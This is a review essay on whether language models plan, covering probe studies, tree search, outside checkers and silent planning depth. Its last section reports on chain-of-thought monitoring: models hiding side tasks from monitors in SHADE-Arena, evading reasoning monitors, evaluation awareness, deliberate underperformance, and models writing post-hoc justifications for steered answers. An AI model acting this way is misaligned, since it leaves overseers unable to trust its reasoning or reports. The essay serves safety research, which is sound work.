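Training a model on correct traces doesn't guarantee that its traces will be valid, even when its answers are correct. For the model trained this way, the trace was invalid in 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23.

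The same experiments bear on planning because iGSM's creators had argued that their models plan. A model's solution typically computes only the quantities the question requires, which suggests that the model works out what it needs before it starts. Puduppully and colleagues object that the training solutions also left out unnecessary quantities. When they trained a model on solutions that computed everything, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems avoided unnecessary steps. They also changed which quantity a problem asked about while keeping the rest of its text. In the version with the most irrelevant information, this raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 1.3% to 9.6%, and the extra steps mostly led towards the original question.

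The paper concludes that the model's ability to avoid unnecessary steps "fails" under this test. But over 90% of the correct solutions still had none, even though each problem included at least six irrelevant statements. The result shows that the original evidence was weaker than it looked and that the model is somewhat biased towards the question it usually gets, but it also suggests that the model can usually select the steps for a new question.

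### How early the answer appears

Large reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B arrived at their answers. They trained probes on the models' activations, interrupted the models and had them answer immediately, and used another model to judge whether the text so far revealed an answer.

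On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. Stopping generation once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the model wrote, and early stopping saved only 30% of tokens. Text and activations matched more closely in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS, but neither model seems to have had the answers to hard questions in advance.

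*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports evidence that seems less favourable to written reasoning. On harder benchmarks, about 32–67% of the reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time. Some of those later tokens could still be useful checking, because a check that finds no error doesn't change the answer.

Probes for an early answer can also mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) looked at moments when a model was about to name a wrong candidate during its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning switched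 on, but Han and colleagues can't tell why because the task, model and probe all changed at once.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using another probe. It finds that activations during a chain of thought mostly contain information about the next few steps, and calls this a "myopic planning horizon". If the later steps aren't in the activations yet, the model has to work them out as it writes.

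### Reasoning towards a fixed answer

In some cases the answer comes before the written reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

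*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did the same with answers to questions. When the researchers steered a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false premises to support that answer, sometimes gave premises from which the answer didn't follow, and often did both.

The clearest case of working backwards comes from the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but Haiku had no calculator and couldn't work out the cosine directly. The user said they had got 4 by hand, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

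By coincidence, the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the written value alone doesn't prove that the model worked backward from the hint. But in the attribution graph, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested other answers, it consistently wrote reasoning that ended at those answers. On a problem that Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64, a wrong hint caused some second-guessing but never changed the result.

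As in the carrot couplet, Haiku planned backward, working from 4 to the cosine, but its written steps show the reverse order.

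## Tree search and outside verifiers

A chain of thought contains a second attempt only if the model writes one. In 2023, researchers began to build software that prompts the model for several possible next steps, stores them and chooses which to pursue. Other systems have the model write a whole plan and a separate program check it, or use the model only to describe the problem to a classical planner. All of these approaches raised scores, but they moved some of the planning outside the network.

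### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, treat each partial solution as a node in a tree. The breadth-first version works like this:

1. The model proposes several next steps for each partial solution.
2. The model scores each of the longer partial solutions that result.
3. The software keeps the $b$ best and discards the rest.
4. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, then returns the best one.

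If $S'_t$ is the set of candidates at step $t$ and $V(s)$ is the model's score for candidate $s$, the software keeps

$$S_t = \arg\max_{S \subset S'_t,\ |S| = b}\ \sum_{s \in S} V(s).$$

The depth-first version follows the most promising step first. When a score falls below a threshold, it backs up to the previous partial solution and tries the next option.

The main test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Starting with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. GPT-4 rated each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". These are its results from May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games:

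| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 attempts | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first step. The best-of-100 row compares the methods at roughly equal output length, since 100 chains took about 6,700 output tokens per game and the tree search about 5,500. The tree search cost more (\$0.74 against \$0.47), but the best-of-100 score assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. Keeping just one candidate at each step already gave 45%, so most of the improvement over a single chain came from comparing options at each step.

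Backing up mattered more on small crosswords. The depth-first version got 60% of the words right, compared with 20% without backing up and 15.6% for chain of thought. GPT-4, acting as the scorer, sometimes rejected correct but obscure words, and a version that never discarded a branch found solutions to three puzzles that the full method missed.

Kambhampati and colleagues object that the tree is really a way to generate varied prompts and has no deeper connection to search. They are right that people set up the prompts by hand for each problem, but the procedure stores alternatives, ranks them by how promising they are and backs up from dead ends, which makes it a search by any ordinary definition.

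### Reasoning via Planning

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, added an explicit prediction of what each action does. In their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), one model proposes actions and, given a different prompt, predicts the state that follows. Monte Carlo tree search then decides what to explore. Each iteration has four phases:

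1. **Selection:** starting from the initial state, follow the most promising actions to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion:** add possible actions there and have the model predict where each leads.
3. **Simulation:** continue from a new state, taking the best-scoring action each time, until the plan reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. **Back-propagation:** use the rewards along the path to update the value of every action on it.

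In the selection phase, the software chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}\,\right],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the state that $a$ leads to. The second term is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried, and $w$ sets how much this counts.

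Take the four-block problem from PlanBench, where orange has to go on red. The hand has just lifted yellow off orange. It can put yellow on red, which blocks the goal, or on the table. Suppose the search has visited this state ten times. It chose red eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and the table twice, with an average of 0.4. With $w = 1$, the two scores are

$$0.6 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{8}} \approx 1.14 \quad\text{(red)}, \qquad 0.4 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{2}} \approx 1.47 \quad\text{(table)}.$$

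The search tries the table option, although its average is lower. The simulation then picks up the orange block, stacks it on the red one and reaches the goal. If that gives a reward of 10 and $Q$ is a plain average, the table option's value rises to $(0.4 + 0.4 + 10)/3 = 3.6$, and later iterations will mostly choose it.

Hao and colleagues tested LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model, on Blocksworld problems grouped by the length of the shortest plan:

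| System | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 attempts | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

The paper's main result is that a small model with RAP beat GPT-4 by a third, but nearly all of that lead comes from the shorter problems. The comparison is also uneven, because RAP's software worked out the legal actions in each state and GPT-4 had no such help. Illegal moves were a common failure at the time, so GPT-4 might have caught up with the same list.

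### Blocks that sometimes don't move

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng et al., 2025) compared these methods on a version of Blocksworld in which every action has a 20% chance of failing. RAP handles chance badly because it keeps only the most frequent outcome of each action. Given a choice between a sure profit of 0.9 and a 60% chance of 1, it takes the gamble because it treats the 1 as certain, though the gamble is worth only 0.6 on average. PlanU instead stores a distribution of returns for each action and gives a bonus to unfamiliar states.

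The paper reports results by plan length. Averaged over all 401 problems, they come to:

| Model | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 16% | 24% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 16% | 35% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15% | 16% | 37% | 48% |

Tree of Thoughts barely improved on chain of thought. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported in *LLM+P* that GPT-4 solved 30% of 20 Blocksworld problems directly but only 5% with Tree of Thoughts, though a limit of 200 seconds per problem may have cut some searches short. In these tests, the large gain on the Game of 24 didn't carry over to Blocksworld.

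PlanU's lead is harder to interpret because PlanU takes its next states and rewards from the environment, whereas RAP was designed to predict them. The random failures also give an advantage to any method that can react to them. An eight-step plan carried out with no retries would succeed at most $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$ of the time, however good it was. The table is therefore decent evidence that PlanU copes with unreliable actions, but weaker evidence that it searches better.

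### Proposer, state predictor, scorer or search code

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, points out that RAP uses the same language model to propose actions, predict states and score them. Hao and colleagues tested the scoring by leaving out parts of it:

| Scores used in Blocksworld | Solved |
|---|---|
| Probability of the action, plus goal conditions met | 88% |
| Both of these, plus the model's own verdict on the step | 91% |
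| Probability of the action only | 46% |
| Goal conditions met only | 21% |
| The model's own verdict only | 14% |
| None | 2% |

Without any scores, the search code, the list of legal actions and the state predictions together solved almost nothing. The most useful single score was the probability that the model gave to an action, which is the proposer's own preference. Another score counts the goal conditions met, which ordinary code can do once the model has predicted the state. This score also includes a large bonus for a finished plan, so dropping it removes both the means of recognising success and the measure of progress. These tests don't show how much the state predictions matter, but replacing them with an exact simulator would.

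Yao and colleagues ran a more direct test on the Game of 24 by giving the two jobs to different models:

| Proposer | Scorer | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

A better proposer added over 40 points, while a better scorer added 10 to 12. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise finds that larger models help by generating better steps, not by judging steps better.

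But tree search isn't worthwhile if the scorer is too inaccurate. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short maths programs. They simulated scorers of different quality by starting with correct judgments and reversing some of them. Tree search did worse than writing five complete answers and picking the highest-scoring one until the scorer was about 90% accurate. GPT-4-Turbo, the best real scorer they tried, was only about 76% accurate at telling correct queries from wrong ones, but 94% accurate on the maths programs. Tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods and improved results by next to nothing.

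Tree search did worse even with far more computing time, which is strong evidence against it as a general remedy for models of that period. This result may not apply to Blocksworld, where code can check perfectly whether a plan is finished.

### Returning the errors to the model

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that a language model should guess and something reliable should check. Their LLM-Modulo framework is a loop:

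1. The model writes a complete plan.
2. Outside checkers test it. VAL can check a PDDL plan, and other programs can check budgets or timetables. A language model may judge only matters of style.
3. A controller collects the objections and sends them back. They can range from "try again" to a full list of errors with suggested repairs.
4. The model writes a new plan, and the loop continues until every strict checker accepts or the rounds run out.

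Any plan the system returns is correct according to the checkers, but the system may not return one, because the model first has to propose a plan that passes.

With VAL checking its plans over up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. It had solved 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems on the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve over 99% of the problems, so the 82% doesn't show that the error messages helped. Showing that would require a control in which GPT-4 was only told to try again. For Mystery Blocksworld, where the first-attempt rate was about 4%, the same calculation gives nearly 50%. GPT-4 scored far below that, so it must have kept failing on the same problems even with VAL's error messages.

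### Models that check their own plans

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can't do the checking itself, so the loop needs an outside program. In their experiments on graph colouring, where connected nodes must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings it had already found.

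The evidence from Blocksworld was never that bleak. An earlier study by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, whose figures Bohnet and colleagues reproduce, found that self-critique raised GPT-4 from 40% to 55%, though an outside checker raised it to 87%. In December 2025, Bohnet and colleagues reported much larger gains for Gemini 1.5 Pro, using an October 2024 version:

| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | Self-critique, majority of 5 verdicts | Outside checker |
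|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

In ordinary Blocksworld, the model's own checks were nearly as useful as VAL's. In the Mystery version, more than 60% of the problems remained unsolved even with a perfect checker, so the proposer was again the limiting factor.

The wording of the critique prompt seems to explain much of the difference from the earlier results. The best prompts had the model look up each action's preconditions, check them and write out the next state. On problems with three to seven blocks, the version without worked examples raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the definitions of the actions from this prompt, final accuracy was 74.4%, and when they also removed the three-step procedure, it was 64%. A prompt that only asked for a chain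 of thought about the plan barely raised accuracy, from 56.1% to 57.5%.

So these models could check a plan by simulating it action by action, but not by reading it over. The smaller Gemma 2 27B, however, made no progress in Blocksworld. The most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan.

Self-critique also used about six model calls per problem, or 14 with five verdicts, while the baseline used one. A fairer baseline would use the same number of calls to generate fresh plans, but it would then need some way to choose among them, which the critique provides.

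### Handing the problem to a planner

The third approach leaves the search to a classical planner. In LLM+P, a person supplies a PDDL file that defines the actions and an example problem description with its PDDL translation. GPT-4 translates the new problem into PDDL, the planner solves it, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

One test problem shows the benefit of this approach. GPT-4's own six-move plan for five blocks matched the planner's except for the fourth move, which put block 2 on block 5 when block 3 was already on block 5. The planner put block 2 on the table instead.

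LLM+P found shortest plans for 90% of the Blocksworld problems, compared with 15% for GPT-4 alone. Without the example translation, it solved no problems in any of the seven domains. GPT-4 does no planning in LLM+P, so its errors are in how it describes the problem. In one attempt without the example, it invented a condition called "empty" and omitted the fact that a block was on the table.

La Malfa and colleagues removed the human-written file. In their system, a model writes both PDDL files, a validator and a planner report errors, and specialised prompts repair the files up to four times. These are the average scores on four PlanBench datasets:

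| Model | Direct answer | With PDDL and a planner | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% | 69.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% | 15.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.7% | 89.7% | 15.0 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 97.6% | 97.8% | under 0.2 |

The planner helped most where the direct score was lowest. GPT-5.4 probably gave its direct answers without written reasoning, so its gain suggests that a planner can substitute for that reasoning. Gemini-3-flash's direct score was already close to the maximum, and the difference the planner made is well within the error of the language model that graded the answers.

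On the longest SokoBench corridors, GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34% with the planner, but Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash from 76% to 68%. A corridor requires no search, so translating it into PDDL only adds a chance of error.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that PDDL helps with long sequences of actions but not with problems that are mostly about satisfying constraints. However, they put Childsnack, the sandwich domain, closer to the second kind, and Gemini-2.5-flash still went from 5.2% to 53.3% on it with the planner. *TESS* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, adds that most such hybrids still work only on small problems and struggle with large numbers of objects.

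### What reasoning models still gain

Tests of reasoning models with a checker are scarcer. Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, a tool that reports the first illegal action in a plan. There were ten problems in each category, with up to 20 blocks:

| Category | Solved | Average number of plans tried |
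|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 1.1 |
| Some blocks need temporary positions | 70% | 1.7 |
| Impossible | 100% recognised | 1.8 |
| Larger blocks can't go on smaller ones | 70% | 2.2 |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack visible | 60% | 3.1 |

o3 recognised every impossible problem, whereas o1-preview had recognised about a quarter in 2024, though o3 also called some solvable problems impossible. The team didn't run o3 without the tool, so its contribution is unknown. On the basic problems, o3 rarely needed a second plan, which leaves little for a checker to do.

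Outside help no longer makes much difference for the best current models on problems the size of PlanBench's, though this may only be because those problems have become easy. On the much larger competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved at least 12 more in Rovers by passing them to any of the classical planners. These problems are already in PDDL, so there would have been no risk of a bad translation. An outside checker is still useful even when a model is right 97% of the time, because its output doesn't show which 3% of its plans will fail.

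## Why a model can plan a rhyme and fail at stacking blocks

Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme before starting a line of verse, while GPT-4 failed about two thirds of Blocksworld problems with five or fewer blocks. The block-stacking half of this contrast is out of date, because the poor results came mostly from older models, or from newer ones that answered without reasoning at length. On the much larger Blocksworld problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 3 out of 45, GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34, five more than the best classical planner.

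The models' rhyming is also less impressive than it sounds. Qwen3 14B misses about 40% of its rhymes, and most open models show little sign of choosing a particular word before they start the line. The contrast between rhyming and stacking blocks remains mainly in small models. Qwen3-4B can rhyme some couplets, but before fine-tuning it solved none of the 2,740 Blocksworld problems that Beresnev's team gave it.

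For the best models, the contrast that still matters is between what the same model can do with and without writing out intermediate reasoning.

### A couplet and a pile of blocks

The two tasks differ in nearly every respect that affects how much planning they need:

| | Second line of a couplet | Blocksworld problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One word, or any word with the right sound | Every condition in the goal at once |
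| Acceptable answers | Several endings, with many possible lines for each | Only legal sequences that reach the goal |
| What to keep track of | The sound, the topic and roughly how much of the line is left | Where every block is after every move |
| Cost of one bad choice | Usually a weaker line | Often an invalid plan |
| Presence in ordinary text | Poems, songs and greeting cards are everywhere | Small examples in textbooks; large solved problems are rare |

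In PlanBench's four-block problem, where the orange block must end up on the red one, only one of the 42 legal four-action sequences from the start state reaches the goal. Longer plans can include harmless detours and still succeed, as GPT-4's six-step answer did. Rhyming is less constrained, because after "grab it" a model can end the next line on "rabbit" or "habit" and lead up to either word in many ways.

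Maar and colleagues argue that a model can rhyme well enough with limited planning ability, and point out that earlier poetry generators rhymed using relatively simple tools.

Whether verse is easier than Blocksworld depends on the problem. If the first letters of the words in a line had to spell the line's last word, that last word would constrain every word in the line, and a model would have to satisfy all those constraints together. Blocksworld becomes fairly easy for a model that has learned to put every block on the table and rebuild from there.

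### What one mistake costs

If each action in a plan is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a plan of $n$ actions is right with probability $q^n$. At 98% per action,

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%, \qquad 0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

Suppose the same model writes a ten-word line of verse and has a 98% chance of choosing each word well. About 18% of its lines will contain at least one weak word, but only 2% will fail to rhyme, because the rhyme depends on the last word. The model will score 98% if people check only the rhymes, and 13% if a plan validator checks its plans of a hundred actions. Part of the difference between the tasks therefore comes from how they are scored, and would exist even if the model were equally reliable at each step of both.

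The calculation doesn't explain GPT-4's results very well. A success rate of 34% on ten-action plans would mean that about 90% of its actions were right, so it should have done much better on shorter plans. It didn't reliably do so, which means something other than accumulated small errors must have gone wrong.

A fixed error rate of 2% doesn't fit the best reasoning models either. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of the lift problems. A model would have an even chance of doing this only if it made no more than about one mistake in 2,500 steps. This was the longest plan GPT-5 got right, so luck may have helped, but even a 1% chance of success would require an error rate of about one in 375.

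Written reasoning could produce such low error rates by letting a model find mistakes before it commits to an answer. If the model in the example corrected nine out of ten of its errors and never changed a correct action to a wrong one, its error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and its success rate on hundred-action plans would rise from 13% to 82%. A modest ability to check can therefore help a lot with long plans, though it would hardly help with a couplet.

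### Four possible explanations

Even without the effect of marking, there are at least four reasons why a model might plan a rhyme silently but need to write out a plan for stacking blocks. More than one could be true, but they predict different things.

- The tasks may need different degrees of planning. A rhyme needs a target and some influence on the words before it, while a puzzle can require a comparison of several courses of action. If this is the main obstacle, silent models should fail wherever the right choice depends on a comparison, even in short problems.
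- Serial depth may be the limit, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Silent accuracy should then fall as the chain of dependent steps gets longer, however few facts the problem contains, and deeper networks should get further.
- Models may learn to plan piecemeal, as Hanna and Ameisen propose. Silent planning should then be patchy, with good results on tasks that are common in training text and little transfer to others.
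- Training may put too little pressure on models to plan silently, or reward it only when the whole computation is already right. Better training examples should then extend silent planning without any change to the network.

Blocksworld doesn't fit the depth explanation well, because choosing the next move takes only a few lookups. A model can find a block from the last action that moved it, without replaying the whole plan. GPT-4 probably had enough layers for this, so its failures on small problems suggest it hadn't learned to do the lookups reliably.

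The results on renamed problems are more direct evidence for piecemeal learning. When the competition problems were given random names, GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of its successes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons in writing, lost only 14 of its 245. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on the renamed problems. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies, but it fits the idea that skills used without written reasoning depend on familiar material, and that written reasoning can partly make up for unfamiliarity.

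The positive results on silent planning come from familiar tasks. Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that had probably appeared in the models' training data, because models tend to do better on those. A model that plans ahead to write "an accountant" may therefore not plan ahead in a domain it has rarely seen.

### Silent planning on star graphs

*The Depth Ceiling* reports the most direct test of how many steps a model can plan silently. Xu and colleagues asked only for the first node on the correct arm of a star graph. Asking for the whole plan would not have kept the task entirely silent, because a model can build later actions on the ones it has already written, even if it doesn't reason first.

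The researchers tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. They counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it beat guessing on at least one of these, with a strict significance threshold of $10^{-5}$. This is a low bar, because a model can pass while being wrong much of the time. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps with examples in its prompt, which means it did detectably better than chance at that depth, but not necessarily well.

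Without examples, GPT-5.4 reached a silent depth of five steps on this task, one more than GPT-4o, which was released less than two years earlier, in 2024. Greater silent depth is therefore very unlikely to explain the large rise in scores on competition planning problems over a similar period.

The number of steps limited the models far more than the size of the graph did. After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5-7B had a perfect score on graphs with ten arms of three steps, which have 31 nodes. It did no better than guessing on graphs with four-step arms, even when there were only two arms and nine nodes. Larger models could handle more arms but improved little on longer arms.

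The three-step limit evidently comes from training that gives no credit for a partly correct method, although limited serial depth would also predict the results above. When Xu and colleagues added layers to their small transformer, it got no further. They also point out that small transformers can reach at least 15 steps almost perfectly if their training includes short searches as well as long ones, as in the work of Saparov's group. Since a network can learn 15 steps from one set of examples and only three from another, a lack of layers does not explain the three-step limit.

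Depth still matters after a model has learned the method. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on arms longer than those in training. In Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were nodes further along the correct arm. The model seems to have worked back from the goal, found the right arm and stopped before reaching the start. Models that never learned the method instead guessed among the start node's neighbours.

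*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) adds a case that combined better training with extra computation. Its training curriculum teaches a model to decide whether one node of a graph can be reached from another, using intermediate "thoughts" that are vectors rather than words. The training data contain only final answers. The task was unsolvable without some intermediate computation, which supports the depth explanation, but the model also needed the curriculum to learn how to use that computation.

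Star graphs are a poor test of the first explanation, that models fail when they have to compare options, because a model can trace the path back from the goal without considering the other arms. GPT-4.1's results are weak evidence for this explanation. All 20 of its successes were in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Miconic, Spanner and Transport. It solved nothing in Sokoban or Floortile, where a careless move can make the goal unreachable, or in Rovers. GPT-5 solved 15 problems in Sokoban, 10 in Floortile and 14 in Rovers. But the competition problems were so large that GPT-4.1 did badly in every domain, so its failures in these three may have had another cause.

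### The same model with and without writing

Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, and these models solved 20-step problems. The same kinds of model managed only three to five steps when they had to answer without writing out the path. Writing gave the models more forward passes, but the training text also showed them the method one step at a time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

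Anthropic's 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its frontier models, avoids that complication by comparing the same model with and without a chain of thought. The model's time horizon for maths, meaning the length of problem, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, was much longer with a chain of thought. The update gives no figures for this finding, which concerns maths, not planning.

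Two further observations in the risk update help to explain the gap:

- Mythos Preview benefits only to a limited extent when filler such as "1 2 3" takes the place of its reasoning. Filler gives the network extra positions to compute at, but no written result to carry from one step to the next. Most of the benefit of reasoning must therefore come from what the text contains.
- When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well. So it wasn't relying on a private code in the exact wording.

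The second result differs from that of the small maze solvers, which learned just as well from another maze's notes. Those networks could probably do most of the search in parallel, while the steps in a hard maths problem tend to depend on earlier results.

Models don't seem to work out much of their written reasoning in advance either. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* used probes to predict upcoming tokens during a chain of thought. The right token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half the time, but only for the next two tokens. The probes predicted further ahead on tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, but were unreliable on commonsense questions. Planning a rhyme several words away is planning far ahead by this standard, and the need to rhyme gives verse the sort of regularity that makes a later word predictable.

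These results favour a combination of explanations. A rhyme needs few dependent steps and is common in training text, so a model can learn to prepare one without writing anything out. Long combinatorial problems need many more steps, and ordinary training does little to teach a model to do them in a single pass. Writing out the steps removes most of the depth limit and lets the model correct itself.

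A better test would give one model both tasks, with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning should hurt long block problems far more than couplets. Researchers could then gradually add constraints to the couplets, such as fixing the first letter of every word. If performance without written reasoning collapsed as the constraints began to interact, the structure of the problem would explain the failure. If it collapsed as soon as the form became unusual, even with easy constraints, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

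### What reading the reasoning can catch

Developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought for signs of harmful intentions. Xu and colleagues think the depth ceiling makes this monitoring more reliable, since a model that can silently plan only a few steps would have to write down a complicated scheme. Their argument is good for long plans that the model has to work out afresh, but much weaker for shorter ones.

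Anthropic makes a similar but more careful argument about Mythos Preview. It has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text fully explains how the model reached its answer, because studies have found many cases of models leaving out unflattering information. It claims that if the text doesn't legibly cover a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it, and any thinking about it has to fit into single forward passes. Anthropic concedes that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need more than that.

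The rhyme studies are a reason to take that concession seriously. In the carrot couplet, Haiku represented a target word and chose words that led to it, though the text didn't reveal the target until the end of the line. A model could in principle hold a judgement like "this is a test" in the same way and let it affect what it does next, which would take no search and very little serial depth.

Anthropic has looked for this kind of influence by reading activations. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from behavioural audits, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice.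 Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 35%.

The 43% doesn't measure how often the written reasoning left out this awareness, since a model can represent something internally and also write it down. One objection in the same post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Still, the method can in principle detect influences that a reader of the text would miss.

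A model may also need very little foresight to pursue an aim over a long task. In block stacking, it can make hundreds of correct moves by looking at the current state and following a rule, such as taking every tower apart and rebuilding it. An AI agent with a simple harmful rule could act on it for hours, using its files and messages to keep track of the current state. A limit on silent look-ahead wouldn't prevent this. Monitors would have a better chance of catching it by checking what the agent does.

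A model that needs to write out its reasoning might still disguise it. Anthropic calls this ability secret keeping and treats it as separate from opaque reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, one of its tests, a model must complete a hidden side task alongside its main one without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That is still low, but the test may be unrealistically hard because the prompt states the secret, which could make the model more likely to mention it.

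Newer models show the same trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, reports that the model showed stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic didn't think they were strong enough to invalidate its safety argument. According to a passage quoted in his *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

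Neither finding shows that silent planning has become deeper, because "covert capabilities" can include secret keeping as well as opaque reasoning, and a model can evade a monitor by wording its reasoning more carefully. Monitors need to be harder to fool if models are getting better at controlling their text, but if models are doing more without text, even a monitor that reads the chain of thought perfectly will miss it.

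The safety margin also depends on how developers train their models. Training on a mixture of short and long problems can extend silent planning well beyond the usual ceiling, and methods like the one in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* could move intermediate steps out of words altogether. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the effect was significant.

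Developers could easily track changes in silent depth by running star-graph tests on every new model with written reasoning switched off. Fine-tuning each model first would bring the result closer to its real limit. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its seven steps are only a lower bound.
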